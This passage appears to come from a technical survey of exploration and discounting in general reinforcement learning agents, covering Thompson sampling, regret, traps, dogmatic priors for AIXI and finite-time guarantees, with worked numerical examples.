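*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat* (Cohen et al., 2020) shows how this happens in a small example with γ = 0.9. A safe action always gives a reward of 1/2. A risky action gives 0 before some unknown step and 1 from that step on. The agent initially assigns probability 1/2 to the risky action never giving a reward and spreads the rest over the possible starting steps, with more on early ones. At the outset, trying the risky action once is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. Suppose the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability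 that it will ever give a reward is now 1/103. Another try takes up a tenth of the remaining discounted weight and is worth at most 0.455, so the agent returns to the safe action permanently. If the risky action starts giving rewards at step 200, the agent gets half of what it could from then on.

The short horizon causes this failure. Under quadratic discounting, another try at step k uses up only 1/(k + 1) of the remaining weight, so from step 204 onward an agent with the same beliefs prefers trying again to giving up.

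*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites a general theorem that a Bayes-optimal agent with an unbounded horizon is strongly optimal in ergodic MDPs, where the agent can always get back to every state. A growing horizon encourages a Bayesian agent to keep exploring, which is enough in these environments. In the class of all computable environments, however, if the horizon grows too fast, any deterministic agent would have to give up too much reward to carry out the necessary tests.

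### Thompson sampling

An agent can also explore by acting on guesses. This method, Thompson sampling, dates from the 1930s and is popular for bandit problems. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) applies it to any countable class of environments.

1. Draw an environment at random, giving each one a chance equal to its current probability.
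2. Follow the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon.
3. Update the probabilities and draw again.

The horizon in the second step leaves out a small share of the remaining weight, and this share shrinks to zero as the agent ages.

In the example with the risky action, each draw after the failure at step 100 has up to a 1 in 103 chance of producing an environment in which the risky action already yields reward, and the agent then tries it. Playing safe provides no evidence against those environments, so their probability does not fall between tries, and the agent is certain to try again after every failure. The tries become rarer because the chance is smaller after later failures, at most 1 in 1,003 after one at step 1,000.

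Leike and colleagues proved that this agent is optimal in mean in every environment of the class. The true environment keeps a positive probability, and so do plausible alternatives until the evidence counts against them, so the agent has a real chance of drawing any of them. If a false environment predicts more reward than the true one can deliver, the agent will at some point draw it, follow its best policy and receive less reward than expected. Eventually, the environments that keep substantial probability are ones whose best policies are also nearly optimal in the true environment.

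The proof works for every summable discount function, including the quadratic one. This does not contradict the 2011 theorem, which concerns deterministic policies and a different notion of optimality.

Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal, because it commits to one policy for a whole horizon. Leike and colleagues describe a class of environments in which a treasure may or may not have appeared two steps away. In the environment where it never appears, the agent keeps checking for it. After the first step, the agent would do better to turn back, but it is committed to going on. Its policy's value is then below the optimal value by at least (γ − γ²)/2, or 0.045 when γ = 0.9, and this happens infinitely often. Leike and colleagues expected that drawing a new environment at every step would fix this under strong assumptions about discounting.

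They left open whether Thompson sampling is weakly optimal. Cohen and colleagues cite this work when they call Thompson sampling weakly optimal, but the work's theorem is about optimality in mean.

### Regret and recovery

Regret over m steps is the total reward the best policy for the true environment would have earned minus the total the agent can expect. Neither total is discounted. Regret is sublinear if regret divided by m tends to zero as m grows, which means the agent's average reward approaches the best possible average.

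No agent can achieve this where mistakes are permanent, so Leike and colleagues require the environment to be recoverable. In a recoverable environment, if an agent follows the worst possible policy until step t and then switches to the optimal one, its value from step t onward approaches what it would have been had the agent acted optimally from the start, as t grows.

"Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments" (Leike et al., 2016) proves that an agent that is asymptotically optimal in mean has sublinear regret in every recoverable environment if its discount weights are positive and decreasing and its horizon grows more slowly than its age. Each condition rules out a different failure. If the weights are zero at some steps, the agent has no reason to seek reward at those steps. If the weights swing between high and low, it may accept large losses whenever they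 are low. If the horizon grows in proportion to its age, it may repeatedly spend a fixed share of its lifetime exploring.

A constant discount factor satisfies all the conditions on the discount function, but it makes recoverability very hard to achieve. In the bus engine example with γ = 0.5, a manager keeps a high-mileage engine forever, although replacing it takes a single period. A manager who had been replacing engines would usually hold a low-mileage one, which is worth more, and this advantage never fades. The problem is therefore not recoverable under these weights. Even the optimal discounted policy loses about 0.3 per period compared with timely replacement, so its regret is linear for reasons unrelated to learning.

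If the horizon grows, a fixed delay matters less and less. Suppose an agent recovering from a mistake gets no reward for ten steps, then earns 1 per step again. The table compares the share of the best attainable value lost over those ten steps with the horizon that holds half of the remaining weight, expressed as a share of the agent's age.

| Discount function | Cost of recovery at step 100 | Cost of recovery at step 10,000 | Horizon at step 100 | Horizon at step 10,000 |
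|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, γ = 0.9 | 65% | 65% | 7% | 0.07% |
| e^(−√t)/√t | 39% | 5% | 14% | 1.4% |
| Quadratic | 9% | 0.1% | 100% | 100% |

The regret theorem applies only if both quantities tend to zero. Geometric weights fail the recovery condition, and quadratic weights fail the horizon condition. The weights e^(−√t)/√t, which Leike and colleagues take from Lattimore's thesis, meet both conditions because their horizon grows with the square root of the agent's age. With these weights, every finite MDP in which the agent can always return to the states worth revisiting is recoverable, even if the agent sees the state only partially. The manager in the bus engine example would start replacing high-mileage engines at step 3 under these weights.

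Low regret does not imply optimality in mean. If each pull of the bad arm loses one unit of reward, an agent that pulls it at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has a regret of only 20 after a million steps. But with a constant discount factor, the agent's expected value falls short of the optimal value by at least a fixed amount at each of those steps, so the gap does not converge to zero.

### Traps

The definitions of asymptotic optimality compare the agent with the best policy from its present position, however it got there. If an agent destroys its only source of reward, every policy then has a value of zero, so the agent counts as optimal from then on. Lattimore and Hutter noted this in 2011, using the example of an inescapable "hell", and considered it unavoidable when an agent has to learn in an environment where mistakes can be permanent.

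An asymptotically optimal agent also has to explore every trap, as Leike and colleagues observe, because there might be treasure inside. Cohen and colleagues formalized this observation as a theorem in 2020. They assume that no policy in the true environment has a value approaching 1, the maximum, because an agent that already earned the maximum could safely stop exploring.

Under this assumption they show that, for any computable plan, any number of steps m and any recognizable situation that keeps coming up, a strongly optimal agent must follow the plan for m steps from that situation infinitely often. Suppose the agent did so only five times. Some other computable environment behaves identically up to that point but gives a reward of 1 forever after the sixth time. The agent would never discover this reward, so it would not be optimal in that environment.

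Suppose a plan has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time the agent tries it. The agent's chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 0.7%, and its chance of surviving infinitely many is zero. The agent can escape destruction only if it permanently loses the opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent "incapacitated", because almost any capable agent in the real world has some means of destroying itself. They prove a slightly weaker result for weakly optimal agents, about opportunities that arise with a positive long-run frequency.

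In this light, AIXI's tendency to stop exploring looks more reasonable, as Cohen and colleagues note. One of them gives the example of wondering as a child whether he would fly if he jumped from high enough, and never testing it.

A more modest goal is for the agent to perform at least as well as a mentor, who might be a person. An agent called Mentee explores only by handing control to the mentor, and it does so more often when it expects to learn more. If its horizon is bounded, Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control tends to zero. But if the mentor performs poorly, Mentee may too, and exploration is safe only if the mentor avoids the traps.

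### Judging an agent in the limit or from the start

Leike and colleagues point out a tension between discounting, which gives more weight to earlier rewards, and asymptotic optimality, which depends only on the distant future. With γ = 0.99, all rewards after step 10,000 together carry about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ of the total weight the agent assigned at step 1. If learning takes that long, a guarantee of asymptotic optimality covers only rewards that had almost no weight at the start.

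Bayes-optimality and asymptotic optimality can favor different behavior in a bandit problem. Suppose one arm is known to pay 0.99, an unknown one of 100 others pays exactly 1, the rest pay nothing, and γ is 0.9. A Bayes-optimal agent pulls the known arm forever and gives up 0.01 per step. Thompson sampling tries about 50 worthless arms before it finds the best one. Even if it pulls each only once, it takes about 5,000 steps to catch up with the Bayes-optimal agent in total undiscounted reward. The version that keeps each guess for a whole horizon takes longer still. Under the agent's discounting at step 1, this search is worth less than pulling the known arm, although only Thompson sampling ends up optimal.

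The alternative is to judge a policy by its expected value from the first step under a prior over environments, as in Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure Υ. A Bayes-optimal agent with the same prior scores highest by definition. The weakness of this standard is that a policy's score depends on the prior.

Leike and Hutter show how bad this dependence can be. Their construction starts with any computable policy π, such as doing nothing, and an ordinary universal mixture ξ. They add an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent departs from it. The new prior, which they call a dogmatic prior, gives ν weight 1/2 and ξ weight ε/2. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ make identical predictions, so no observation can change their relative weights. Departing from π is worth at most ε/(1 + ε). With ε = 0.01, the agent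 therefore sticks to π as long as it expects π to be worth more than 0.01.

An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score almost as low as possible under the original mixture. Conversely, any computable policy, including doing nothing, scores close to the maximum under a suitable prior. In a bit-prediction task, a dogmatic prior could keep AIXI following a policy that gets one bit in three right, which is worse than guessing.

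How much harm a prior can do depends on the discounting. If the agent cares only about the current step, threats about the future can't affect its choices, and AIXI succeeds at predicting bits. If the agent has a fixed lifetime of m steps, Leike and Hutter construct a prior under which every policy is optimal. With two actions, the prior scrambles the first m actions with every possible m-bit key, all weighted equally, so the rewards during the agent's lifetime no longer depend on what it does.

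A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This criterion needs no prior, but every policy meets it in the class of all computable environments. Wherever a rival policy departs from the original, some environment gives a reward of 1 forever for taking the original policy's action and 0 for taking the rival's.

Leike and Hutter attribute these failures to a lack of time. A discounting Bayesian agent has to start collecting reward before it knows much, so it relies on its prior and explores too little to correct the prior's biases. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats the conclusion that a bad prior can keep AIXI from ever acting optimally and recommends the same remedy, adding an exploration component such as Thompson sampling.

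A designer can partly combine Bayes optimality with optimality in mean by including the mixture ξ in the class of environments and giving it a prior probability close to 1. Thompson sampling then draws ξ nearly every time and acts like the Bayes-optimal agent, but it still draws other environments often enough to be optimal in mean. Leike and colleagues note that its expected value from the start can be arbitrarily close to the maximum.

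### Guarantees for a finite number of steps

None of the guarantees for general environments includes a convergence rate. Leike and colleagues think one is probably impossible without further assumptions, because the class of environments is so large. In finite MDPs, rates exist and depend heavily on the discount factor. Leike's thesis quotes a bound by Lattimore and Hutter on how many times a learner falls more than ε short of the optimal value. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound is proportional to 1/(ε²(1 − γ)³), so raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies it by 1,000.

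Recent work on finite-time guarantees is also limited to MDPs. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) focuses on problems where 1/(1 − γ) and the numbers of states and actions are all large, and assumes that rewards and transition probabilities never change. *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (2026) removes the penalty for long horizons in MDPs with a known last step, assuming that total reward is at most 1.

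*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) uses a constant discount factor, and therefore a fixed effective horizon, in its main analysis of general environments. It leaves other discount functions to an appendix.

Moghimi and colleagues encounter the growing horizon when they extend their planning method to problems without a last step. Under hyperbolic discounting, the ratio of each step's weight to the previous step's weight approaches 1, and their guarantees fail. They therefore cap this ratio at a value below 1. With κ = 0.05 and a cap of 0.99, the weights are hyperbolic for about 80 steps and geometric after that. The cap also bounds the agent's horizon, as the guarantees for Inq and Mentee require, but the agent stops becoming more farsighted after those 80 steps.
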